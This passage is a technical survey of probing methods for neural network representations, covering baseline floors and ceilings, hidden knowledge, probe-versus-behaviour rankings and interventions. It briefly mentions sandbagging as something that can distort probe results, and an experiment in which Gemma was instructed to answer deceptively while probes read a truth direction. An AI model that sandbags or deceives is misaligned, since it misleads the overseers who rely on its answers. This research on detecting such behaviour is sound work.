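Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo's two upper layers, with ELMo's own word vectors as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits more information about coarse parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The first layer's lead over the second therefore fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that easier access to word identity had inflated it. The first layer still came out ahead, although the second had scored higher on selectivity.

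In RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available in the word vectors fades, while the rest lasts much deeper into the network. Conditional probing did not change the findings for named entities or sentiment.

A comparison between models needs a baseline that uses features computed from the text, which are the same for every model. Each model has its own word vectors, so a baseline that used those would differ between models.

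### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Neither kind of subtraction takes account of how much there was to find. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg adds an upper reference point. Let T be the property that the probe predicts, I the full input, and O a restricted part or simple description of it that the researcher chooses in advance. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from O:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

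Var(T | O) is the variance in T that remains once O is known, and E takes its average. The result is an R², the share of the variance in T that the best prediction explains. The ceiling is the same quantity with I in place of O, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. A probe's score then becomes

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

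One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probes predict a quantity that depends both on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced and on how much a gene's activity really varies between cells. The floor uses sequencing depth alone. On one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, and on another it was 0.57, which looks much worse. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97:

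(0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57

(0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13) = 0.52

The probes recovered 57 and 52 per cent of the headroom. Most of the difference between the raw scores came from how well sequencing depth alone predicted the labels.

The ceiling can also differ between datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the test data changed so that measurement noise dominated, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the conditional gain, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly in this task, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered was 78 per cent before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the scores fell because the data had become less informative. Without the ceiling, either drop would have suggested that the hidden states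 had become less informative.

### Four published claims

Garg then computed floors for four well-known probing results on Othello, places and dates, truth, and the attributes of users.

In Othello, the full list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. A baseline that used only the move number and the square's position had an accuracy of 0.62. A richer baseline, which also used who had placed a disc on the square but didn't simulate flips, scored 0.80. The linear probe scored only 0.74 with black/white labels. With mine/yours labels, it scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92 per cent of the headroom. The black/white score gives no evidence that the network represents anything beyond the placing of discs. But a score below the floor doesn't show that a network lacks the information, since the mine/yours probe found it in the same network.

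**Places and dates.** Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's hidden states to predict where a named place is, or when a person lived or a work appeared. Garg's floor uses only the strings of two to four characters in the name. The scores are R², and the shares assume a ceiling of 1.

| Target | Floor | 7B model | 70B model | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
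| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling predicts a lot about where in the world a place is, and the probes predict much more, but not for places in New York City. There, the 70B model's score of 0.36 lies within the floor's 95 per cent interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's 0.22 lies below it. Because the larger model scored better, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a spatial model of the city. Garg points out that the larger model might just make better use of borough names and numbers in the place names. The gap of 0.14 between the models is real under either explanation, so it doesn't show which one is right.

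A text classifier that used only wording scored close to chance at separating true statements from false ones on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The exceptions were the two datasets that compare numbers, where it scored 0.99 ("larger") and 0.97 ("smaller"), so a high probe score within either one is weak evidence about a model. The classifier did not transfer to Spanish translations. It scored 0.49 on them after training on both number datasets, and 0.50 on negated translations after training on city statements with and without "not". Wording therefore can't explain the LLaMA-2 probes' scores of 0.96 to 0.99 on the same tests.

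The 13B and 70B models are almost tied on these tests, but they differ widely where the wording is misleading. A text classifier trained on "larger" statements got every "smaller" statement wrong, because the same numbers now had the opposite label. The 13B probe also got almost every statement wrong, which is close to the result expected from wording alone, while the 70B probe was near chance. When trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations, the 13B probe did better, scoring 0.75 against 0.37 for the 70B probe and 0.35 for the text classifier. These gaps may therefore reflect how strongly each probe relied on misleading cues, and they don't consistently favour the larger model.

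**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, and about as well when given only the user's side. Language models wrote the conversations as role-play to reflect each attribute, so results on them can't show whether Llama represents its users.

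With so little headroom, the normalised score becomes unstable. A lead of about two points over the floor for gender becomes 27 per cent of the headroom, and a deficit of about one point for education becomes −24 per cent. Garg recommends comparing raw scores in such cases.

### Ranking models on the same text

If two models receive identical inputs, they share a floor and a ceiling. The difference between their recovered shares is then

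(score of A − score of B) / headroom

so normalising can't change which model comes first. It only stretches the gap.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for whether a user's request requires outside information, some processing, or an action that changes something. A request counted as correct only if all three answers were right. The best text baseline scored 86.0 per cent on 920 requests, and the probes scored 94.8 for Gemma 2, 94.0 for Llama 3.1, and 92.5 for both Qwen 3 and Mistral. Gemma's probe therefore covers 63 per cent of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, and Mistral's covers 47. Rescaling the scores this way widens Gemma's lead over Mistral from 2.3 points to 16, but it raises the standard error by the same factor, from about 1.1 points to 8, so the evidence that Gemma is ahead is no stronger.

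Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" when the report already contains the answer. The text baselines fell to 36–39 per cent and the probes to 58–62 per cent. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the cues the baselines use, although misleading wording clearly affects them too. Qwen moved from a tie for last to first, but with so few requests, the four-point range across models is no larger than the standard error of a difference between two models.

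Two models with the same text baseline may still differ in how well they pass on surface cues. The largest comparison, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), probed 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters for the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim. A single text classifier had an AUROC of 0.789, while the probes scored between 0.695 and 0.757. Adding hidden states to the text classifier did not improve it for any of the 22 models. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest probe score. Within the Qwen3 family, the score fell to 0.704 at 14 billion parameters and recovered only to 0.725 at 32 billion.

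All the models read the same claims, so the text alone can't explain this order. Most likely, a linear probe can extract the useful words more easily from some models than from others, in which case the ranking has little to do with medical knowledge. Probe size may also matter. A wider hidden state gives a probe more room to overfit, and Tayebi Arasteh trained all the probes on 14,425 claims with the same penalty on the weights.

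Surface cues are also easier to read from some layers of a network than from others. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify the input token very well in the earliest layers and less well in the middle ones. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark. In Pythia models, the baseline accuracy for telling apart texts from different periods varied by up to 29.1 points between layers. If the best layer is early in model A and in the middle of model B, their probes may have different access to the same words. Conditional probing with shared text features is a better check here than subtraction, because it doesn't penalize a model for discarding a cue that the text supplies anyway.

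Different datasets have different floors. In Garg's study, a probe on a chemistry model had an R² of 0.56 for one property of molecules, almost the same as the 0.57 for scGPT, but it recovered 69 per cent of its headroom, compared with 52 per cent for scGPT. Prompt templates can cause a similar problem. If a template adds the same words to every example, a word-count floor hardly changes, but the probe reads the hidden state after different text. If the format differs between the classes, as it did in the reasoning benchmarks, the floor can rise to a perfect score.

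### How far to trust the reference points

For released language models, both reference points are rough. The floor depends on the quality of the text classifier and its training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text baseline for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe that scored 0.87 would beat the first baseline but not the second, so the baseline and the probe should be trained on the same number of labels.

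The baseline score also depends on what information the researcher lets the baseline use. On Othello, a non-linear probe with black/white labels closed 72 per cent of the gap between the simplest baseline and perfect accuracy, but only 45 per cent of the gap when the baseline recorded who placed each disc. A baseline that roughly guessed which discs had been flipped would lower the share further.

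Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for the language models because nobody can estimate it from the probe's training data. This choice can lower a positive share of headroom recovered but never raise it. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the 70B model would have recovered 88 per cent of the headroom instead of 77. A floor that is too low raises the share, so the two errors may partly cancel, but there is no way to tell by how much.

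In principle, the input text contains all the information that the hidden state does about a place's location, just as it does about a statement's truth. The floor is below the ceiling only because a classifier can't learn the world's geography from the probe's training examples. A model may close that gap by recalling facts from its training or by inferring something from the input, and the recovered share doesn't show which.

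## Whether probe rankings agree with what models say and do

Researchers can also rank models by how well they answer questions, and this ranking may differ from one based on probe scores. Suppose the probe for model A scores higher than the probe for model B, but B gives more correct answers. A may encode information that it doesn't use in its answers. The probe may also have supplied something that A lacks, such as a rule the probe learned from its labelled examples. Or the two tests may measure different things.

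### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer shows only a model's first choice, while a probe can score every candidate. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge in a way that treats the model's answers and the probe alike. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score each one, and calculate K, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is much like an AUROC for a single question.

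K depends on the scoring function. External functions use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues try three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal functions can also use hidden states, and the one they use is a linear probe on the question and answer together. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

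One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

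The full study has about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models and added the dataset's correct answer if it had not come up. The probe had the highest K for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external function's, but the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama.

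These percentages don't show which model has the higher K. A model with a K of 0.4 externally and 0.6 internally would have a gap of 50 per cent, while one with 0.7 and 0.8 would have a gap of only 14 per cent, although both its scores are higher. Llama's gap is small because asking it whether an answer was true worked comparatively well.

Whether internal and external scores rank the three models alike depends on the candidate answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each model gets right under four ways of choosing an answer:

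| Chosen answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable of the 1,000 samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Best of the samples by probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Best by probe score, with the correct answer always included | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

When the candidates are only the model's own samples, probability and probe score rank the models in the same order: Llama, Gemma, Mistral. Including the correct answer puts Gemma last by probe score but would hardly change the ranking by probability, because an answer that never came up in 1,000 samples has a very low probability. Gemma leads Mistral by 3.9 points on ordinary answers and trails it by 6.3 in the last row. With about 1,700 questions, these differences are roughly 2.8 and 4.0 times their standard errors, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to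 chance.

In the table, Llama appears to hide more than Gemma, since accuracy rises from the first row to the last by 56 per cent for Llama and by 22 per cent for Gemma, but Gemma had the larger gap in K. Although the two comparisons use different external baselines, how much a model appears to hide clearly depends on how one measures it.

For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that sampling can miss knowledge. The probe is unlikely to have learned these facts in training, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions. But it may have learned something about style, because its correct training examples were the model's ordinary answers, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder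 text. A baseline trained only on the text of these answers would show how much this matters.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a simpler case, in which the model can only answer YES or NO. They gave it premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, such as an added "not".

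Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. It seems that the hidden states encode the correct answer but the model can't output it.

But the model's output also contained most of this information. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, before choosing one. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. If the model must choose between the two, it answers YES when this margin is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The margin still tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887.

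For example, a valid conclusion might have a margin of 4 and an invalid one 2.5. The model answers YES to both, but a threshold of 3 would classify both correctly. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such threshold on 29 logical structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin close to zero and raising accuracy to 82 per cent, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed.

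So the model did have information it didn't express, as the probe indicated, but most of that information was available without a probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the output margin's in the 0.6B model and only 0.008 higher in the 8B model (0.989 against 0.980, with the difference calculated before rounding). Anyone who claims to have found hidden knowledge with a probe should report this output-margin baseline, which requires no training.

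*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an extreme example. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and let the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2, respectively. The second logit is either −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. It is wrong whenever Z is 1, and a probe that reads Z from the hidden state is right on all of those errors. But Z can be read just as well from the second logit, so no information has been lost before the output.

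They also compared the final hidden state with the logits in a real model, Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt listed six name-item pairs, and the model had to recall the item for one of the names. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier trained on the hidden state was right 14.0 per cent of the time, and one trained on the logits 18.1 per cent. Their log losses were almost equal. This is a weak test, because each classifier had only 20 training examples per item, but it gives no sign that the hidden state contained more information than the logits.

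### Three sizes for the same gap

The choice of measure has a large effect on the difference between the models in Villuri and colleagues' study:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 8B minus 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 | 0.348 |
| Forced YES or NO, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 | 0.443 |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 0.132 |
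| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.093 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.025 |

The 8B model leads the 0.6B model by 0.443 on forced answers, 0.093 on the margin and 0.025 on the probe. The difference in scale between accuracy and AUROC isn't the main reason these leads disagree, because they also disagree on accuracy alone. By that measure, the 4B model leads the 0.6B model by 0.423 on forced answers, 0.117 after the threshold repair and 0.052 on the probe.

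The largest gap is the relevant one for someone using the models as they are, since a model that always answers YES is useless for this task. The margin better indicates what a small adjustment could recover. The probe's small gap is harder to interpret because both scores are close to the maximum, and because Villuri and colleagues read the hidden state at the answer token in the 0.6B model but at the last input token in the larger ones.

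The models' order can also change when they answer freely. The 4B and 8B models tie on probe accuracy, but the 4B model scores 8.4 points higher on free answers. This is mostly because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as wrong. Of its other responses, 93.7 per cent were correct. A mismatch between probe and behaviour can therefore come from formatting rather than logic.

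Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (Spearman correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. A different prompt could therefore greatly change the behavioural gap between two models.

The margin is also an imperfect baseline. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. It separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

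### What the probe may have supplied

A high probe score may also reflect something other than the judgement the researcher wants to measure. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt and trained new probes on the 0.6B model's hidden states. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, which is still high for a task that is impossible without the premises. The probes were probably detecting conclusions that sounded implausible by themselves. For invalid conclusions that swapped two roles but used the same words, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This larger drop is much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

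They then designed a task without such clues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether it ends at a given position. Each false position was the correct end point of another path, so the position alone revealed nothing, and a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little sign that the model distinguished true positions from false ones. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore still distinguish true from false internally in one task and barely do so in another, and probes can help tell these cases apart.

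Most studies of hidden knowledge let the model write its own answer and train a probe to predict whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this by having models write the conclusion themselves. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for probes. The correctness labels came from keyword matching, which favours answers with certain wording. When two stronger language models supplied the labels instead, the text features scored 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe scored 0.818.

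This is because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. Such failures can raise a model's probe score and so distort a ranking, as can mentions of sandbagging in a model's reasoning.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Jin and Rinard trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data showed only the robot's first and last states, and the probes had to recover the states in between. If the model's hidden states merely listed the commands, a probe could learn from its labels what each command does and work out the robot's states itself.

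Jin and Rinard therefore trained another probe to predict where the robot would be if the commands had different meanings, for example if "turn right" made it turn left. This task is just as hard for the probe, but the language model never learned those meanings. The difference between the two probes' accuracies is evidence of what the model contributed.

They made this comparison for two groups of states. States in the first group came after as many steps as the training programs had, so the model had seen such states as final states. States in the second came after fewer or more steps. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the unfamiliar group (about 58 against 51 per cent), but after subtraction the familiar group scored higher (about 15 against 7 points). So a higher raw score doesn't necessarily mean that a model does the task better. Both groups come from a single model,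 so the result doesn't show how often this correction would reverse a ranking of two models. The correction also depends on the alternative meanings. When only left and right were swapped, the difference was about zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the labels being too similar, since the swap usually just mirrors the robot's path.

### Facts traced to the training data

Ye and colleagues compared probes and answers in the OLMo 2 models, which they chose because the training data are public and they could count how often a subject occurred. Their rare facts concern subjects that occurred exactly once. The results below are percentages on four-option questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. SAPLMA is another method that predicts correctness from hidden states.

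| Measure | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, academic facts | 75.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| Linear probe, academic facts | 80.2 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| SAPLMA, academic facts | 75.7 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| Correct answers, rare facts | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| Linear probe, rare facts | 84.3 | 82.2 | 84.3 |

On academic facts, the linear probe's ranking of the three models is the reverse of the ranking based on their answers. SAPLMA ranks the smallest model last, which matches the ranking based on answers. Here too, the prompt affects the ranking. On facts from the web, the linear probe's score fell from 83.3 for the 7B model to 78.3 for the 32B model, but with five worked examples in the prompt, it rose from 81.5 to 85.3.

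Ye and colleagues warn that absolute values cannot be compared across measures, so the 30-point gap between the 7B model's two scores on rare facts does not measure the amount of hidden knowledge. They therefore rank 48 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, once by accuracy and once by probe score. The 7B model on web facts ranks 23rd by accuracy and 5th by probe score, which they interpret as a failure to express knowledge. The 32B model on academic facts ranks 1st by accuracy and 23rd by probe score, and they conclude that the gap narrows with scale.

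At least part of the narrowing comes from comparing ranks. Both lists have the same 48 places, so if some combinations are higher on the probe list, others must be lower. Accuracy rises with model size and the probe score mostly doesn't, so the larger models are bound to lose places on the probe list.

On two sets of questions about events after the training data ended, the linear probe scored 60.9 and 64.3 for the 7B model, and 50.6 and 51.1 for the 32B model. Neither model can have learned what happened, so the 7B model's lead of 10 to 13 points can't reflect better knowledge of these events. Its probe may have used clues in the questions, and could use the same clues on facts the model had seen.

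### Probe scores and answers during training

Comparing versions of one model avoids many differences in width and architecture. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that when developers fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on instructions, its errors on the name-and-item task fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Both measures therefore rank the fine-tuned version above the earlier one. Later stages of training changed both much less.

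Probe accuracy and models' answers agree less well during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Over 2,400 steps of such training on code, another OLMo model's share of correct answers fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while probe accuracy showed no clear trend. The fall is only about twice its standard error, with 300 questions at each stage, and a probe could miss a small loss of information. In a second series of measurements, the accuracy of new probes trained at each stage fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The accuracy of a probe that Ravulapalli and Chadha trained once and left unchanged fell to 0.714, partly because the probe no longer matched the hidden states.

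### Grammar and the probability of a sentence

Researchers often test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives "These dogs like to jump" a higher probability than "These dogs likes to jump". *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) compares this test with mass-mean probes in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the paper reports how often each method favoured the grammatical sentence.

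The probes did worse than probabilities in small models, but this disadvantage shrank and then reversed as models grew. The difference ranged from 13.4 points in favour of probabilities to 6.9 in favour of the probe. The gap between the two models at the ends of this range is therefore about 20 points larger when measured by probe than by probability. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, however, the gap between a small and a large model was smaller when measured by probe. There is no general rule for converting one kind of gap into the other. Li and Kim probed only the last layer, which may suit some models better than others.

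Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on English sentences and scrambled versions of them, then tested the probes on other languages. The AUROCs for separating acceptable from unacceptable Italian sentences show that the order of models can change:

| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
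| Sentence probability | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Probe | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

By probability, both Llama models are ahead of both Gemma models. By probe score, Gemma-2-9B comes first and the smaller Llama last.

The probe and probability rankings differ at least partly because they measure different properties. The probability of a sentence depends on its grammar, but also on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is, so a common mistake can be more probable than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning. Gemma's Italian results therefore don't show that it is hiding its knowledge of grammar. In English, Wang and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between probe scores and probabilities (0.09 to 0.47), and probabilities were better than probes at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones.

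### Predicting performance after fine-tuning

The best evidence that probe scores can track performance across models comes from Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. They fine-tuned 25 encoders on six language tasks, including judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, then used a regression to predict each encoder's performance from its probe accuracies. With only three probe scores, the prediction errors were about 40 to 80 per cent smaller than with random numbers.

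Probe accuracies therefore help predict how useful a model will be, but this result probably overstates how well. Zhu and colleagues had 84 probe scores per model, from seven probing tasks and 12 layers. They chose the three scores that best predicted performance on each task, out of about 95,000 possible sets. Of the 25 encoders, 20 were copies of four others that they had deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text. This damage may lower both probe scores and performance, which would make prediction easier than with 25 separately developed models. The regression can also give a probe score a negative weight, so even an accurate prediction doesn't mean that the model with the higher probe score performs better.

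## Interventions: whether models use what a probe can read

Models may not use the information that probes read, even when probe scores and answers rank the models in the same order. Researchers test whether a model uses this information by editing its hidden states in three main ways.

Let h be a hidden state and v a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weights divided by their length. Removing the direction gives

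h′ = h − (h·v)v

All inputs now have the same value, zero, along v. If the output gets worse, the model probably needed something that varied along that direction. Adding the direction, or steering, gives

h′ = h + a v

where a sets the strength of the push. A push towards "true" should make the model more likely to treat a false statement as true, if it uses that direction for its judgement. In a swap, also called activation patching, the researcher copies a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another. A swap needs no probe, but it transfers everything in the vector and not only the property of interest.

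### Decodable information that may go unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One encoder was trained only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help it with the task. Another was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. A small non-linear probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.79 per cent accuracy on the first encoder and 82.93 per cent on the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

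Most of this information came from the word vectors that both encoders started with. When the encoders started with random word vectors instead, the probes scored 63.07 and 63.75 per cent. Both scores are still above chance, so the encoders picked up some information about tense whether or not the task required it. Ravichander and colleagues did not edit any hidden states, so their experiment shows that the training task didn't require tense, but not that the finished encoder ignored it.

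They also trained encoders on the artificial task of deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders did the task equally well, but probes detected the "c" less accurately in them. A larger model may therefore get a higher probe score just because it has room for information that its task doesn't require.

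Amnesic probing directly tests whether a model uses the information a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always choosing the most common label, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94 per cent of them right before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

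| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

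The probes could read the starts and ends of phrases quite well (always choosing the most common label would score about 59 per cent), yet removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by about 0.6 and 1.1 points more than removing random directions did, so BERT may use this information slightly.

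Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removing a property (p = 0.871). With only six properties, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ranking the properties by damage also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage from about −0.1 to 0.6, which is still not significant. The phrase boundaries are a good counterexample to the claim that high probe accuracy implies use, but six properties are too few to show that accuracy and use are unrelated.

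### Edits that change moves and truth judgements

Some edits change the output as expected. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's hidden states until their non-linear probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. They then counted the legal moves on the edited board that the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network wasn't just recalling a familiar game. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by pushing hidden states along their linear "mine" and "yours" directions.

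This network made strong use of its board representation, even though linear probes for black and white had done badly on it. By contrast, probes could read the board in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network, but the network seemed not to use it.

Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2's hidden states along truth directions found by linear probes while the model judged whether statements were true. Shifting them toward "true" made the model more likely to call false statements true, and shifting them the other way had the reverse effect. Directions from mass-mean probes changed the answers more than directions from logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.

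### Decoding without effect, and effect with weak decoding

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with swaps of hidden states between images in a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them like tokens. They had trained it to count black squares and rectangles, which it did with 100 per cent accuracy. In one test, they used an image containing only object A and another containing objects A and B. They copied the hidden state at A's patch from the two-object image into the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, even though the patch showed the same object in both images.

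In the layers where swapping object patches changed the network's answer, linear probes could read the total count only poorly from those patches. In the final layers, probe accuracy rose above 90 per cent, but swapping the patches no longer changed the answer, apparently because they had already finished passing information to the separate summary token that the answer comes from. Probes could read the count from the summary token with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network was still writing new information into the token in the middle layers, which would override a swap.

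The final layers give the clearest results, because a probe could easily read the count there but the count had no effect on the answer. The middle layers are harder to interpret because the swap moved the whole hidden state, which may have included a non-linear code for the count or partial signals that the network had not yet combined. With three or four objects, swaps often moved the answer towards the right count without reaching it. If the count stops affecting the answer at different depths in two models, comparing their probes at the last layer could reveal little about the information either model uses to answer.

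Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started with a truth direction that affects behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and read its hidden states at layer 20. A probe along this direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing the direction changed 18.1 per cent of the model's "True" or "False" answers.

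They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features out of a possible 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6.8 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 12.1 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 0.7 per cent.

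A feature can align with a probe's weights but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's scores on actual inputs, removing them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers. So the probe contained useful information about which features matter, but its weights alone identified them poorly.

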